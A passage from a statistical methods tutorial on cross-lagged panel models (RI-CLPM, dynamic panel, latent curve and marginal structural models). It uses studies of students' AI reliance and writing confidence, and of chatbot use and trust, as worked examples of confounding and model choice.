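With three waves and one degree of freedom, the data can contradict the model in only one way. Cao (2026), in *The Random Intercept Cross-Lagged Panel Model as a Statistical Model*, also proves that a sufficient count does not guarantee identification. When the lagged paths are the same at every transition, three or more waves identify the model exactly when a certain matrix has an inverse. For two variables, this condition is:

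(1 − b₁) × (1 − b₂) − c₁ × c₂ ≠ 0

The expression is zero when some combination of deviations carries over in full from one wave to the next. Such a combination never fades, so it looks the same as a difference in usual level, however many waves the study has. Du and Yu's estimates give 0.676 × 0.579 − 0.023 = 0.37, which is well above zero. A value close to zero would be a warning that we can barely separate the two with the data.

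### From correlations to a fitted model

**Correlations across lags.** Before fitting anything, an analyst can run the previous section's check for stable levels. In Du and Yu's data, the average correlations of each variable with itself are:

| Waves apart | Reliance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.587 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.435 |
| 3 | 0.360 | 0.350 |

The correlations fall more slowly than they would from carryover alone, which suggests stable differences between people. The formulas above give a carryover of 0.34 and a stable share of 37 percent for reliance, and 0.41 and 32 percent for confidence. These are only starting figures because the formulas leave out any influence of reliance and confidence on each other.

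A model that fits well is of little use if the scale changes its meaning or hardly varies within people. *Fitting RI-CLPM Is Not Enough* (Dang and Ma, 2026) reviewed 186 published applications. Many reported sample size and reliability, but far fewer consistently reported measurement invariance, the share of variance within people or a sensitivity analysis. Du and Yu tested invariance after averaging the items of each scale into two bundles. Holding the loadings equal across waves did not significantly worsen the fit (p = 0.625). They did not report testing whether the intercepts were equal, but this model does not need equal intercepts.

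**Specification.** The model has four parts. *Using lavaan* and *Using Mplus*, two online guides with annotated code, set them out for the R package lavaan and for Mplus. For Du and Yu's variables, typical lines in lavaan would be:

| Part | Typical line |
|---|---|
| Random intercepts, with every loading fixed at 1 | `RIrel =~ 1*rel1 + 1*rel2 + 1*rel3 + 1*rel4` |
| One deviation per variable and wave | `wrel1 =~ 1*rel1` |
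| Lagged paths between deviations | `wrel2 + wconf2 ~ wrel1 + wconf1` |
| Variances and covariances | `RIrel ~~ RIconf` |

Loadings of 1 mean that a student's usual level counts equally at every wave. *Using lavaan* advises fitting the model with `lavaan()` rather than the more familiar `sem()` or `cfa()`, which add default settings that can misspecify it.

**Residuals of the observed scores.** The three parts of each observed score already add up to the full score, so the analyst has to fix any further residual at zero. Mplus adds one by default, and *Using Mplus* includes a line of code to remove it.

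Du and Yu's first model, fitted with a Python package, estimated such a residual for every score as well as the deviation. The results were unstable. Fitting the same model in lavaan showed that the data determined only the sum of the two variances, not how much belonged to each. For reliance in the first wave, the residual variance was estimated at −6.10, although a variance cannot be negative, and the variance of the deviations at 6.65, both with standard errors of about 71. Their sum, 0.55, is a sensible size for a scale from 1 to 5.

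The reason is easiest to see in the last wave. A random error in November and a real new change in November both add to the variance of the November score, and without a later wave we can't tell which of them persists. Once Du and Yu fixed the residuals at zero and kept the random intercepts uncorrelated with the first-wave deviations, the estimates were stable. They stress that the problem was the specification, not either program.

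Fixing the residuals at zero moves measurement error into the within-person deviations rather than removing it. With a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.93 for reliance and 0.95 for confidence, error would make up a modest share of the within-person variance, roughly 10 and 7 percent. The true shares are probably higher, because alpha doesn't capture errors that all the items share.

Researchers can estimate the error with further restrictions, such as equal error variances at every wave. The result is an older model called STARTS, which according to Usami needs at least four waves to be identified and perhaps ten to give stable estimates.

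**Equal paths over time.** An analyst can estimate each lagged path separately for every transition or once for all of them. A single estimate is more precise if the path is equal across transitions, which the analyst can test by comparing the fit of the two versions. Letting all twelve paths vary did not significantly improve the fit of Du and Yu's model (chi-square difference 4.46 with 8 degrees of freedom, p = 0.814), so they kept the version with four paths.

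The test is not conclusive, because the waves were unevenly spaced. The first two waves were about nine weeks apart, as were the last two, but the summer gap was about 21 weeks. In the Mplus thread, Hamaker advises against setting paths equal over unequal intervals, since carryover normally decreases with time. Du and Yu therefore also tested the summer transition alone and found no significant difference (p = 0.689). In scale points, the path from confidence to reliance was −0.250 over the summer and −0.231 in term time.

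If deviations faded at the same weekly rate all year, the fitted paths would imply correlations between April and September of about 0.42 for reliance and 0.39 for confidence. The actual correlations were 0.59 and 0.63, about as high as those over nine weeks of term. Du and Yu infer that the relationship survives a break in teaching. Alternatively, both variables may change little while students have no coursework to write. In that case, the paths describe effects over half a semester of study rather than over a fixed number of weeks.

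**Inadmissible estimates.** Before interpreting any path, the analyst should check for negative variances and for correlations below −1 or above 1. The variance of a random intercept is sometimes negative. In the thread, Hamaker interprets this as a sign that the model is too complex for the data and that people do not differ stably on that variable. The analyst can then remove that random intercept and keep the other. Estimates elsewhere in the model can also be inadmissible. When Usami analysed the Minnesota smoking data with paths and residuals free to vary over time, the RI-CLPM gave improper estimates, and he had to hold the residual variances and covariances equal across waves.

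An autoregressive effect near zero is not an error. The random intercept may account for all the stability, or the waves may be too far apart for deviations to last from one to the next.

**Comparison with the CLPM.** The CLPM is the RI-CLPM without the random intercepts, so a chi-square difference test can compare the two. The ordinary test rejects the CLPM slightly too rarely, because the CLPM fixes the intercept variances at zero, the lowest value a variance can take. Comparing the two models' estimates is also useful, because a better fit does not show whether the choice of model affects the conclusion.

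### The estimates

Du and Yu used all 387 students, including the 89 who missed at least one wave. They used full-information maximum likelihood, which draws on whatever answers each student gave and relies on the same assumption about dropout as multiple imputation. Neither students' first scores nor their early changes predicted who dropped out.

| Quantity | Standardised estimate | p |
|---|---|---|
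| Carryover of reliance (b₁) | 0.324 | < 0.001 |
| Carryover of confidence (b₂) | 0.421 | < 0.001 |
| Confidence to later reliance (c₁) | −0.276 | < 0.001 |
| Reliance to later confidence (c₂) | −0.085 | 0.072 |
| Correlation between random intercepts | −0.342 | 0.133 |

The model fitted very well, with a chi-square of 7.44 on 17 degrees of freedom (p = 0.977) and a root mean square error of approximation of zero. A correct model would fit this closely in only about one sample in 40. Among the 298 students who answered all four waves, the chi-square was 11.80, which is more typical.

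When a student's confidence fell below her usual level, her reliance on AI tended to be above its usual level at the next wave. The standardised path of −0.276 uses within-person standard deviations, which are smaller than those of the raw scores. In scale points, the path is −0.239. If the student whose usual confidence is 3.7 scores 2.7 while her reliance is at its usual level of 2.66, the model predicts reliance of about 2.90 and confidence of about 3.28 at the next wave. For a more typical dip in confidence of about 0.77 points, the predicted rise in reliance is less than 0.2 points.

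The path from reliance to later confidence was negative, as the erosion theory predicts, but not significant. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.18 to +0.01, so the data are compatible with anything from no erosion to a moderate amount. When Du and Yu used only the students with complete data, the estimate was −0.100 and p fell to 0.037. Because significance depends on which students are included, the finding is neither established nor refuted, as Du and Yu acknowledge. In their power simulation, the study had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size.

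The two paths differed significantly from each other (p = 0.003), but this does not show that compensation is the stronger process in general. A single harsh comment might lead a student to use AI within weeks, while lost practice may take years to reduce her confidence.

The random intercepts had a correlation of −0.342, which suggests that students who usually rely more on AI are usually less confident. But the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Du and Yu used a likelihood-ratio test, which gives the same answer whether the model expresses the link as a correlation or a covariance, and got p = 0.133. They did not rely on the standard error of 0.154, which might make the correlation seem significant.

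In the first wave, stable differences between students accounted for about 31 percent of the variance in reliance and 26 percent in confidence. Most of the variation was therefore within students, which favours this method. Many measures of chatbot use and trust may have much less within-person variation.

### What the CLPM would have given

Du and Yu reported no CLPM, but the estimates follow from their published correlations and the formula in the previous section. For the path from confidence in February to reliance in April, the correlation across waves is −0.35, the correlation within February is −0.24, and reliance correlates at 0.57 with itself:

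(−0.35 + 0.24 × 0.57) ÷ (1 − 0.24²) = −0.23

| Transition | Confidence to later reliance | Reliance to later confidence |
|---|---|---|
| February to April | −0.23 | −0.11 |
| April to September | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| September to November | −0.17 | −0.07 |
| RI-CLPM, all transitions | −0.28 | −0.09 |

In both models, the paths are negative in both directions, and the path from confidence to reliance is clearly larger. Removing people's stable levels made that path stronger and left the other about the same. The two models standardise by different amounts of variation, so unstandardised estimates are fairer to compare. In scale points, the path from confidence to reliance averages −0.19 in the CLPM and is −0.24 in the RI-CLPM. The reverse path goes from −0.08 to −0.10, a change much smaller than its uncertainty.

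Stable differences can create false effects in the CLPM, as the previous section showed, but here they mainly weakened a path. Cao derives the CLPM paths to expect when the RI-CLPM is the true model. Applying the same algebra to Du and Yu's estimates reveals two biases in opposite directions.

One bias is dilution by stable differences that have no lagged effect, as in the previous section. When two students differ by one point in confidence but had the same reliance in that wave, on average about 0.25 points of the gap is a difference in their usual levels of confidence. In the RI-CLPM, only the remaining 0.75 points affect later reliance. The other bias is the false effect, which arises because the more confident student also tends to have a slightly lower usual level of reliance, and her next reliance score will drift towards it.

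| Scale points | Confidence to later reliance | Reliance to later confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Within-person path | −0.239 | −0.098 |
| Dilution | +0.060 | +0.029 |
| False effect from related usual levels | −0.016 | −0.022 |
| Expected CLPM path | −0.195 | −0.091 |

The expected paths are close to the CLPM averages of −0.19 and −0.08. Dilution outweighs the false effect for the first path, and the two nearly cancel for the second. The false effect could have outweighed dilution if the stable shares had been larger, the correlation between usual levels stronger, or the true effect weaker.

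The choice of model would still have changed what many researchers reported. Pooling the three CLPM estimates for the path from reliance to confidence gives about −0.08 with a standard error of roughly 0.03, which is significant at the 0.01 level, so a team using the CLPM would probably have reported that AI reliance erodes confidence. The RI-CLPM estimate is no smaller, but its standard error is 0.048 because the model estimates each student's usual levels from only four scores.

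The RI-CLPM's more cautious results seem justified here, because the CLPM underestimates the longer-term correlations. Between the first and last waves, the CLPM implies correlations of 0.22 for reliance and 0.23 for confidence, but the observed correlations are 0.36 and 0.35. The RI-CLPM implies about 0.37 and 0.34.

### From lagged paths to causes

The path from confidence to reliance appears in both models and in the complete data, but it is still an association over time. The random intercepts remove only influences that stay the same throughout the study. For example, a teacher's harsh criticism of a story in April might lower a student's confidence at once and also lead her to use AI for her next assignment to get a better grade. Her confidence would fall before her reliance rose, but the fall would not have caused the rise. Du and Yu recorded gender, grades and familiarity with AI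 only in the first wave, so these measures cannot be used to detect such events.

A single event of this kind would need a strong influence to explain the whole path. It would have to account for roughly 28 percent of the within-person variance in each of current confidence and later reliance, assuming it was equally related to both and unrelated to current reliance. Several weaker influences that occur together, such as poor grades, a heavier workload and stress at home, could also explain the path.

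The lagged paths also leave out any lasting loss of confidence that AI caused before February 2025, because the random intercepts would include it. The negative correlation between the random intercepts, if real, could reflect such a loss, or it could mean that less confident students adopted AI more readily.

Both measures are self-reports, so a student who feels discouraged might describe her writing and her AI use more negatively without having changed how she works. Logs of what she asked the AI to write would help distinguish a change in her mood from a change in how she works. Du and Yu also had no preregistered analysis plan, which matters most for the borderline result on erosion.

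They recommend giving students ungraded practice in writing without AI early in each term, which they say would address "the mechanism this study established". The data make this a promising idea to test. A trial could assign the practice to a random half of the classes, check whether it raised confidence, and measure how much each half relied on AI later in the year. Even then, practice might reduce reliance by improving students' skills rather than their confidence. To test for erosion, researchers would instead have to randomise how much of the writing students may delegate.

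## Choosing among models for stable confounders

A random intercept is one way to represent a stable confounder, and whether it removes the bias depends on how the confounder acts. The RI-CLPM assumes that a stable trait shifts all of a person's scores by the same amount and is unrelated to the person's deviations from their usual level. In other models, the trait affects the person again at every wave, so its influence builds up. The choice between these models matters most for people who have only recently started using a chatbot.

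### A constant shift or a repeated push

Some traits plausibly work as the RI-CLPM assumes. A man who likes to tick high numbers will report more trust than he feels in every wave. This habit raises all his scores equally and has no bearing on how his trust recovers after a chatbot gives him a wrong answer. It therefore belongs in the random intercept I₂, which the model adds to every score:

Trust(i, t) = m₂(t) + I₂(i) + w₂(i, t)

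The lagged paths link only the deviations w, which the habit does not affect.

General trustfulness probably works differently. A trustful woman gives the chatbot the benefit of the doubt every week, and part of last week's trust is still there when she does. The dynamic panel model, which economists developed, therefore puts the trait inside the lagged equations:

Use(i, t) = a₁(t) + A₁(i) + b₁ × Use(i, t − 1) + c₁ × Trust(i, t − 1) + e₁(i, t)

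Trust(i, t) = a₂(t) + A₂(i) + b₂ × Trust(i, t − 1) + c₂ × Use(i, t − 1) + e₂(i, t)

These are the CLPM's equations plus A, a personal input added at every wave. The model also lets A correlate with the first wave's scores, because the input may have been acting for years before the study.

The random intercept I affects each score directly, but its effect on one score doesn't carry over to the next. The input A₂ affects the current wave's trust directly and the next wave's trust through b₂, while A₁ affects trust through use. Usami calls A an accumulating factor because its effects carry forward in this way. Researchers have sometimes confused the two kinds of factor. In a 2021 paper, Usami points out that the personal factor in the general cross-lagged panel model accumulates, so that model and the RI-CLPM control for different things. The model's developers had described the factor as a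 stable trait like the RI-CLPM's.

Suppose that half of a woman's trust carries over from each wave to the next and that her personal input adds 1 each wave. If we ignore chatbot use, random events and changes that affect everyone, her trust stops changing when the input replaces what fades. That level, L, satisfies L = 1 + 0.5 × L, so L = 2. If she starts at 0 as a new user, her trust takes several waves to approach 2.

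| Waves since she started | Trust | Distance from long-run level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Many | 2 | 0 |

A warier user with an input of 0.5 has a long-run level of 1, so he starts only 1 point below it. Among new users, long-run levels are therefore strongly negatively correlated with first deviations from those levels, but the RI-CLPM fixes this correlation at zero.

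### When the two models agree

For people who settled long ago, the two models can be identical. Write a settled user's trust as her long-run level plus a deviation, L + w(t), and put this into the dynamic panel equation:

L + w(t) = A + b × (L + w(t − 1)) + e(t)

At the long-run level, A + b × L = L, so these terms cancel and leave w(t) = b × w(t − 1) + e(t), which is the RI-CLPM's equation with L as the random intercept. The same cancellation works with two variables. Usami credits the general result to Andersen's (2021) *Equivalent approaches to dealing with unobserved heterogeneity in cross-lagged panel models*. If the lagged paths are constant and the process has been running long enough, both models give the same cross-lagged effects.

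This helps explain an apparent change in Usami's position. In the 2021 paper, Usami repeats an earlier argument that including a stable trait factor is equivalent to controlling for unmeasured stable confounders. In a later review, Usami says that the factor only partly absorbs them, and compares including it to subtracting each person's true average. The factor fully absorbs these confounders for settled users with constant paths, and partly absorbs them otherwise.

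Constant paths are a restriction even for established users. Suppose a chatbot gains a memory feature, and the carryover of trust rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The woman's long-run level rises from 2 to 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5, so her trust starts climbing again, to 2.2 and then 2.32. People with smaller inputs climb less, so the differences between people are no longer constant. A dynamic panel model can handle this if its paths can differ between waves.

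Uneven gaps between waves can cause the opposite problem. If 40 percent of a deviation lasted the nine weeks between Du and Yu's term-time surveys and it kept fading at the same rate, 12 percent would last the 21 weeks over the summer. If a student always marks her confidence one point too high, keeping her score one point up in the dynamic panel model takes an input of 0.6 over a term-time gap and 0.88 over the summer, but the model has only one value for both. The RI-CLPM can represent her constant error. Researchers can let the weight of the input vary by wave in the dynamic panel model, but this makes the model harder to estimate and interpret.

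### Surveys that catch people settling in

To see how much bias new users can cause, suppose that everyone in a panel started using a chatbot one wave before the first survey. At the three surveys, people are then at 1, 1.5 and 1.75 times their personal input. Use and trust both follow this pattern, and neither affects the other. The inputs to use and trust each have a variance of 0.25 and correlate at 0.6. The remaining variance is 1 in every wave, and it is temporary and unrelated between the two variables.

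The RI-CLPM, with paths free to differ between waves, reproduces all the variances and covariances of these data exactly, and none of its variances is negative. But it estimates cross-lagged effects, in both directions, of 0.06 from the first wave to the second and 0.08 from the second to the third, although the true effects are zero. The dynamic panel model with equal paths also reproduces the data exactly, and it estimates these effects as zero.

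The false effects come from people whose inputs to both use and trust are high. Their use and trust are still rising, so someone with high use in one wave tends to gain trust by the next. A single constant level per person cannot account for that rise.

If the first survey takes place on the day people start, the RI-CLPM fails more visibly, because an exact fit would require a random intercept variance of about −2.1, and a variance can't be negative. Removing that random intercept, as Hamaker usually advises when its variance is negative, would be a mistake here because people do differ, and their differences are growing. Removing both random intercepts would turn the model back into the CLPM, which would show a false effect of about 0.10 between the second and third waves.

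One remedy is to let the first deviations correlate with the random intercepts, which adds four covariances. Usami calls this version the predetermined RI-CLPM. It is equivalent to the dynamic panel model when the paths are equal. In the Minnesota smoking data, the two models gave identical coefficients and standard errors with equal paths, but their results differed with unequal paths. A drawback of this version is that the variance no longer splits neatly into a stable share and a within-person share.

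Researchers can make the problem easier to spot by asking panel members when they started using a chatbot. If the cross-lagged effect shrinks towards zero when the analyst leaves out everyone who started in the past few waves, settling in is a likely explanation, though chatbot use may really have a larger effect on beginners.

### Fixed-effects lagged models

Economists often treat the personal input as a fixed effect, meaning a separate constant for each person that can be related to her use and trust in any way. They can remove the constant by subtracting one wave's equation from the next:

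Trust(3) − Trust(2) = change in a₂ + b₂ × [Trust(2) − Trust(1)] + c₂ × [Use(2) − Use(1)] + e₂(3) − e₂(2)

The input A₂ appears in both waves, so it cancels. Ordinary regression still gives the wrong answer because a random event that raises trust in the second wave increases the change on the right of the equation and reduces the change on the left. For settled users with a true carryover of 0.5 and no effect of use, the regression gives a carryover estimate of −0.25. With three waves, subtracting each person's own average gives the same result, so the simple method from the first section is unreliable when the equation includes the previous wave's trust.

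The traditional solution relies on first-wave trust, which cannot contain the second wave's random event. In the absence of an effect of use, the carryover is:

b₂ = [Cov(Trust 1, Trust 3) − Cov(Trust 1, Trust 2)] ÷ [Cov(Trust 1, Trust 2) − Var(Trust 1)]

For the new users above, this gives (0.6875 − 0.875) ÷ (0.875 − 1.25) = 0.5, the correct value, even though their trust has not settled. The estimate becomes unstable when carryover is close to 1, because first-wave trust then barely predicts the next change and the denominator approaches zero.

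Another solution is to estimate the dynamic panel model by maximum likelihood in structural equation software, treating A as an unobserved variable that correlates freely with the first scores. *How to Deal With Reverse Causality Using Panel Data* finds in simulations that a cross-lagged model with fixed effects protects against bias from reverse causality under a wide range of conditions, while conventional panel models do not.

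Reverse causality is a serious possibility in chatbot studies, since someone who catches an error this week may well use the chatbot less next week. Rohrer and Murayama point out that the simplest fixed-effects model, which relates trust to use in the same wave, assumes that this never happens. Lagged models allow it, but if use also changes trust within the same wave, the lagged estimates will be biased in both the CLPM and the dynamic panel model.

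### Adding personal growth

Since new users change in a systematic way, it may seem natural to give each person her own trend. The latent curve model with structured residuals does this by adding a slope S to the random intercept:

Trust(i, t) = I₂(i) + (t − 1) × S₂(i) + w₂(i, t)

The deviations w then follow the same lagged equations as in the RI-CLPM. If the paths and residual variances can change over time, the model needs at least four waves.

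A straight line fits some stages of adoption better than others. The best line through 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75 misses the points by as much as 0.23. If the first survey takes place one wave later, the points are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and the best line misses them by at most 0.11. Any change the line doesn't capture stays in the deviations and can bias the lagged effects.

The more serious risk is that the slope removes the effect under study. Suppose some people's chatbot use rises by one hour each wave while others' stays level, and each extra hour adds two points of trust one wave later. In the first group, use and trust both rise in a straight line. The model attributes the rise in use to one slope and the rise in trust to another, leaving almost nothing to the path from use to trust. Usami warns of this problem. The preprint *Random Intercepts and Slopes in Longitudinal Models* also finds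 that slopes can add bias, because they adjust for changes that the exposure may have caused.

Slopes help when something outside the process moves each person along their own straight line. For example, an employer that gradually introduces and promotes AI tools might steadily raise both use and trust, even if neither affects the other. The RI-CLPM would then give a false effect that slopes could remove. Usami accepts this use of slopes but doubts that real confounders often follow such a simple line. The data look much the same whether the trend comes from outside the process or is part of it, so a researcher needs other information, such as the employer's schedule, to decide. *To Detrend, or Not to Detrend, That Is the Question* (Falkenstroem, Solomonov and Rubel, 2023) describes the same controversy in studies of psychological interventions, where the long-term trend may be the improvement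 researchers want to explain.

Two related models have further drawbacks. In the latent change score model, the personal factors also have to describe the group's average growth. Usami notes that unless the paths are equal over time, rescaling the scores can change the estimated effects, so recoding a trust scale from 0–10 to 1–11 could alter a conclusion about chatbots. The general cross-lagged panel model adds the previous wave's residuals as predictors, but these are already part of the previous scores. They therefore enter the model twice, which can make the estimates imprecise and hard to interpret. Usami suggests studying growth and lagged effects in separate models.

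### Measured traits or unmeasured ones

In an influential 2022 critique of the RI-CLPM, Oliver Lüdtke and Alexander Robitzsch used algebra and simulations to argue that it properly accounts for unmeasured stable confounders only under quite limited conditions. Models of this type depend heavily on assumptions about the form of the confounder's influence, and each gives biased estimates when the data come from a process that another model describes. The new users above and the student who marks her confidence too high are both examples.

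Lüdtke and Robitzsch suggested a CLPM that also uses scores from waves before the previous one as predictors. Usami replied that this model still has no stable factor, so it can capture only a limited range of differences between people. The extra scores may be enough if the confounder acts only through recent use and trust, but an earlier example showed that they are not enough for a trait that acts directly at every wave.

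They also objected to what the RI-CLPM estimates. In their view, studying how people vary around their own average ignores potentially important causes of the differences between people, and so departs from the original causal question. Usami treats this as a disagreement about the estimand and answers that the CLPM's effects are usually a mixture of within-person and between-person effects. That is correct, but it does not make deviations the right target for every study. For example, a regulator who wants to know what a year of heavy use does to users' beliefs needs an estimate for the whole year of exposure, whichever model is used.

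*Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* describes a choice between two strategies. A researcher can adjust for the traits she has measured, which requires assuming that they include every important confounder. Or she can use latent variables to capture stable influences she hasn't measured, which requires assuming that those influences act in a particular way.

One clear advantage of measured traits is that their influence can take almost any form. Suppose bad press lowers trust among well-educated users in the third wave only. An analyst who recorded education can give it a separate effect in each wave, whereas a random intercept or a constant personal input allows no such change. Of the two strategies, only measured traits work in a study with just two waves. In longer studies, researchers can combine the strategies by adding measured traits, with wave-specific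 effects, to an RI-CLPM or a dynamic panel model. The latent factor then has less to account for, so errors in its assumed form matter less.

### Traits that may not exist

*Illusory traits* (Bailey, Hübner and colleagues, 2024) showed by simulation that a random intercept with a large variance may reflect changing causes that the model leaves out, rather than a stable trait. Many slow processes acting together can produce data that look as if they contain traits, even when nothing about the people is permanent.

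In a short study, slow change is hard to tell from no change. Suppose that half the variance in trust is short-lived, with a carryover of 0.3 from one wave to the next, and half depends on something slow, such as a person's circle of colleagues, with a carryover of 0.95. The correlation of trust with itself is then 0.625 after one wave and 0.496 after two. From these correlations, the formulas in the previous section give a stable share of 43 percent. The true share is zero, because the slow influence also fades, losing half its strength within 14 waves.

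Bailey and colleagues did not conclude that researchers should go back to the CLPM. In their simulations, the RI-CLPM's lagged effects had less causal bias than the CLPM's even when the traits were illusory. A simple calculation shows why. Take the earlier example, in which stable parts that correlate at 0.6 gave the CLPM false effects of 0.115, but let those parts change slowly. With three waves, the false effects become:

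| Carryover of the slow part | False effect in the CLPM | False effect in the RI-CLPM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a true trait) | 0.115 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.107 | 0.024 |
| 0.85 | 0.091 | 0.049 |
| 0.70 | 0.066 | 0.052 |

The random intercept removes most of the bias when the confounder hardly changes during the study, but only about a fifth when the confounder's carryover is 0.70. A dynamic panel model with equal paths gives the same figures as the RI-CLPM here, so changing the form of the stable factor does not fix the bias from a confounder that changes over time.

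Other work supports both halves of this result. *A note on the occurrence of the illusory between-person component* (Robitzsch and Lüdtke, 2024) derived the exact conditions under which leaving changing processes out of a model produces false trait variance. *Spurious effects in random-intercept cross-lagged panel models* (Sorjonen, Nilsonne and colleagues) found in simulations that the RI-CLPM can give false effects when a temporary but persistent state affects both variables. A stressful month that makes people use a chatbot more and check its answers less could be such a state.

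The random intercept can also absorb part of a real effect. *Random Intercepts and Slopes in Longitudinal Models* reports that the intercept may lead researchers to underestimate effects over longer lags, because it picks up variance from intermediate steps omitted from the model. If chatbot use slowly erodes someone's habit of checking answers, which then raises her trust, the intercept in a short study may capture her weaker habit as if it were a stable trait. The intercept variance is therefore best understood as a statistical adjustment, regardless of its label in the model.

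### Why better fit does not decide the matter

Different causal models can reproduce the same observed means, variances and covariances, so choosing the model that fits best, as researchers often do, may not identify the right one. In the panel of new users, the RI-CLPM and the dynamic panel model both fitted perfectly with one degree of freedom each, but only the RI-CLPM gave false effects. A fourth wave would reveal a small difference in fit. If the RI-CLPM's estimates from the first three waves were carried forward, its predictions would differ from the new correlations by at most about 0.04.

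A model can also fit perfectly when every candidate is wrong. The RI-CLPM reproduces the three waves exactly in all four rows of the table above, including the three with false effects. An analyst who compared it with the CLPM would be right to prefer it, but might then mistake the remaining effect for a real one.

In the Minnesota smoking data, the dynamic panel model and the predetermined RI-CLPM fitted better than the ordinary RI-CLPM, which Usami attributes to their greater flexibility. When the paths could vary over time, the models differed in which cross-lagged effects were significant. The better fit suggests that the constant-shift assumption was too rigid for these adolescents, but it does not show that a constant input is the correct alternative or that no changing confounder remains.

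Poor fit is more informative, because it can rule a model out. A CLPM that badly underestimates the correlations between distant waves is misspecified, even if researchers can't tell from the data how. Choosing among the remaining models requires knowledge from outside them. Hamaker recommends considering the study's design, the patterns in the data and the research question, and learning from disciplines that have had the same debate. Murayama and Gfrörer (2024), in *Thinking clearly about time-invariant confounders in cross-lagged panel models*, assume that unmeasured stable confounders exist and work out the conditions under which each model estimates the causal effect with reasonable accuracy. A researcher can then consider which of those conditions are realistic for her participants.

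### Matching the model to the confounder

For studies of chatbot use, the arguments above suggest the following choices.

| Belief about the confounder | Example | Model |
|---|---|---|
| It shifts every score by a constant | A habit of ticking high numbers | RI-CLPM |
| It acts at every wave, on people who settled long ago, and the paths are constant | Trustfulness among long-term users | RI-CLPM or dynamic panel model, which should agree |
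| It acts at every wave, on people who are still settling | Trustfulness among new users | Dynamic panel model, or predetermined RI-CLPM |
| It moves each person along her own line, for reasons outside the process | A gradual rollout at work | Latent curve model with structured residuals, with at least four waves |
| The researcher has measured it, and its influence varies between waves | Education during a burst of bad press | Any of these models, with the trait as a predictor at each wave |
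| It changes during the study | A new job or a stressful month | None of these alone; measure it and use methods for changing confounders, such as weighting |

Most panels of chatbot users probably contain both settled and new users, and most researchers will hold more than one of these beliefs. Usami advises fitting the model that matches the most plausible process and running the alternatives as sensitivity analyses. To avoid choosing whichever result looks best, researchers should specify the main model, the alternatives and the smallest effect that would matter before they look at the estimates.

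Researchers should report every model's cross-lagged effects in the same raw units, with confidence intervals, including any model that gave impossible values. Overlapping intervals are a poor test of whether the models agree, because all the models are fitted to data from the same people. A better test is to resample the participants many times, refit the models each time, and report an interval for the difference between their estimates.

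If every plausible model gives an effect in the same direction and large enough to matter, the researcher can report the main estimate and give the others as a range. If one model gives 0.08 and another gives zero, she should say which assumption the evidence for an effect depends on, such as that participants had settled into using chatbots before the first survey. She should not average the two estimates or favor a model because it fits best or gives a significant result. If the intervals are too wide to show whether the models agree, she should report that the results are inconclusive.

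## Dealing with confounders that change over time

Removing people's usual levels accounts for stable confounders but not for events such as a heavy workload or a breakup, which can change both how much someone uses a chatbot and what they believe. Mund, Johnson and Nestler (2021) point out in *Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models* that such events can confound the RI-CLPM and the latent curve model with structured residuals.

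### Shared and personal events

An election campaign might raise everyone's chatbot use by an hour a week and lower everyone's trust by two points. Giving each wave its own average, called a wave effect, removes both changes, along with the average effect of a model update that reaches everyone at once. But wave effects remove only the average change. If the campaign mainly affects people who follow politics, their use and trust will shift relative to everyone else's, and these differences will still confound the estimate.

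Wave effects do nothing about personal events, which happen to different people at different times. Suppose that everyone has a one-in-five chance of a busy week, which adds 5 hours of chatbot use and 4 points of trust, because people with no time to check answers get used to accepting them. Chatbot use itself has no effect. If a person's use otherwise varies with a standard deviation of 2 hours, the within-person slope for the same week is:

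(5 × 4 × 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (2² + 5² × 0.2 × 0.8) = 3.2 ÷ 8 = 0.4 points of trust per hour

This bias does not affect the lagged paths of the RI-CLPM if the extra 4 points of trust fade like any other change in trust. The trust score for the busy week already includes those points, so adjusting for it accounts for whatever remains of them a week later. But if trust rises only in the week after the busy one, the path from use to later trust will be 0.4. Events that last for several waves can also bias the lagged paths, as the previous section showed.

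Researchers can ask about workload, relationships and other likely confounders in every wave and adjust for the answers. This works well if chatbot use does not affect the confounders.

### When trust is both a confounder and a consequence

Trust in a chatbot can lead people to use it more, and using it can then raise their trust. Trust halfway through a study is therefore both a consequence of earlier use and a confounder for later use. Workload can also be both if managers give more work to people who finish it quickly with a chatbot.

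Suppose 400 people use a chatbot for two months, each either heavily or lightly in a given month. Half are heavy users in the first month, and we can treat who they are as random. To keep the numbers simple, suppose trust and workload go together, so that at the midpoint everyone is either trusting and busy or wary and unhurried. Heavy use makes people more likely to be trusting and busy, so 100 of the 200 heavy users are in that state at the midpoint, compared with 50 of the 200 light users. In the second month, 80 percent of the trusting and busy people use the chatbot heavily, compared with 20 percent of the others.

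Final trust is 40 for someone who was wary at the midpoint and then used the chatbot lightly. Being trusting and busy at the midpoint adds 20 points, and heavy use in the second month adds 4.

The estimand is the difference in average final trust between everyone using the chatbot heavily in both months and everyone using it lightly in both. Heavy use in the second month adds 4 points. Heavy use in the first month raises the share of the group who are trusting and busy by 25 percentage points, which adds 0.25 × 20 = 5 points. The true effect is therefore 4 + 5 = 9 points.

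Neither of the usual analyses gives the true effect. Final trust averages 60 among people who used the chatbot heavily in both months and 41.5 among those who used it lightly in both. This difference of 18.5 is twice the true effect, because people who already trusted the chatbot at the midpoint were more likely to use it heavily afterwards. Comparing people who were in the same state at the midpoint gives a difference of 4. This adjustment removes the confounding, but it also removes the 5 points that the first month's use added by changing trust and workload.

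Adjusting for wariness can also create a new bias. Someone who is still wary after a month of heavy use is probably more sceptical by temperament than someone who is equally wary after a month of light use. If that scepticism also lowers final trust, comparing equally wary heavy and light users makes heavy use appear to reduce trust.

*Analysis of Longitudinal Studies With Repeated Outcome Measures* (Keogh, Daniel and colleagues, 2017) shows that ordinary regression can still estimate a narrower quantity, the total effect of one period's exposure, if the analyst adjusts for earlier exposures, outcomes and confounders. In the example, the total effect of heavy use in the first month is 5.6 points. The extra 0.6 arises because heavy use in the first month makes heavy use in the second more likely.

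### Marginal structural models

A marginal structural model describes the average potential outcome under each sequence of exposures. For the example, it is:

average final trust = 45 + 5 × (heavy use in month 1) + 4 × (heavy use in month 2)

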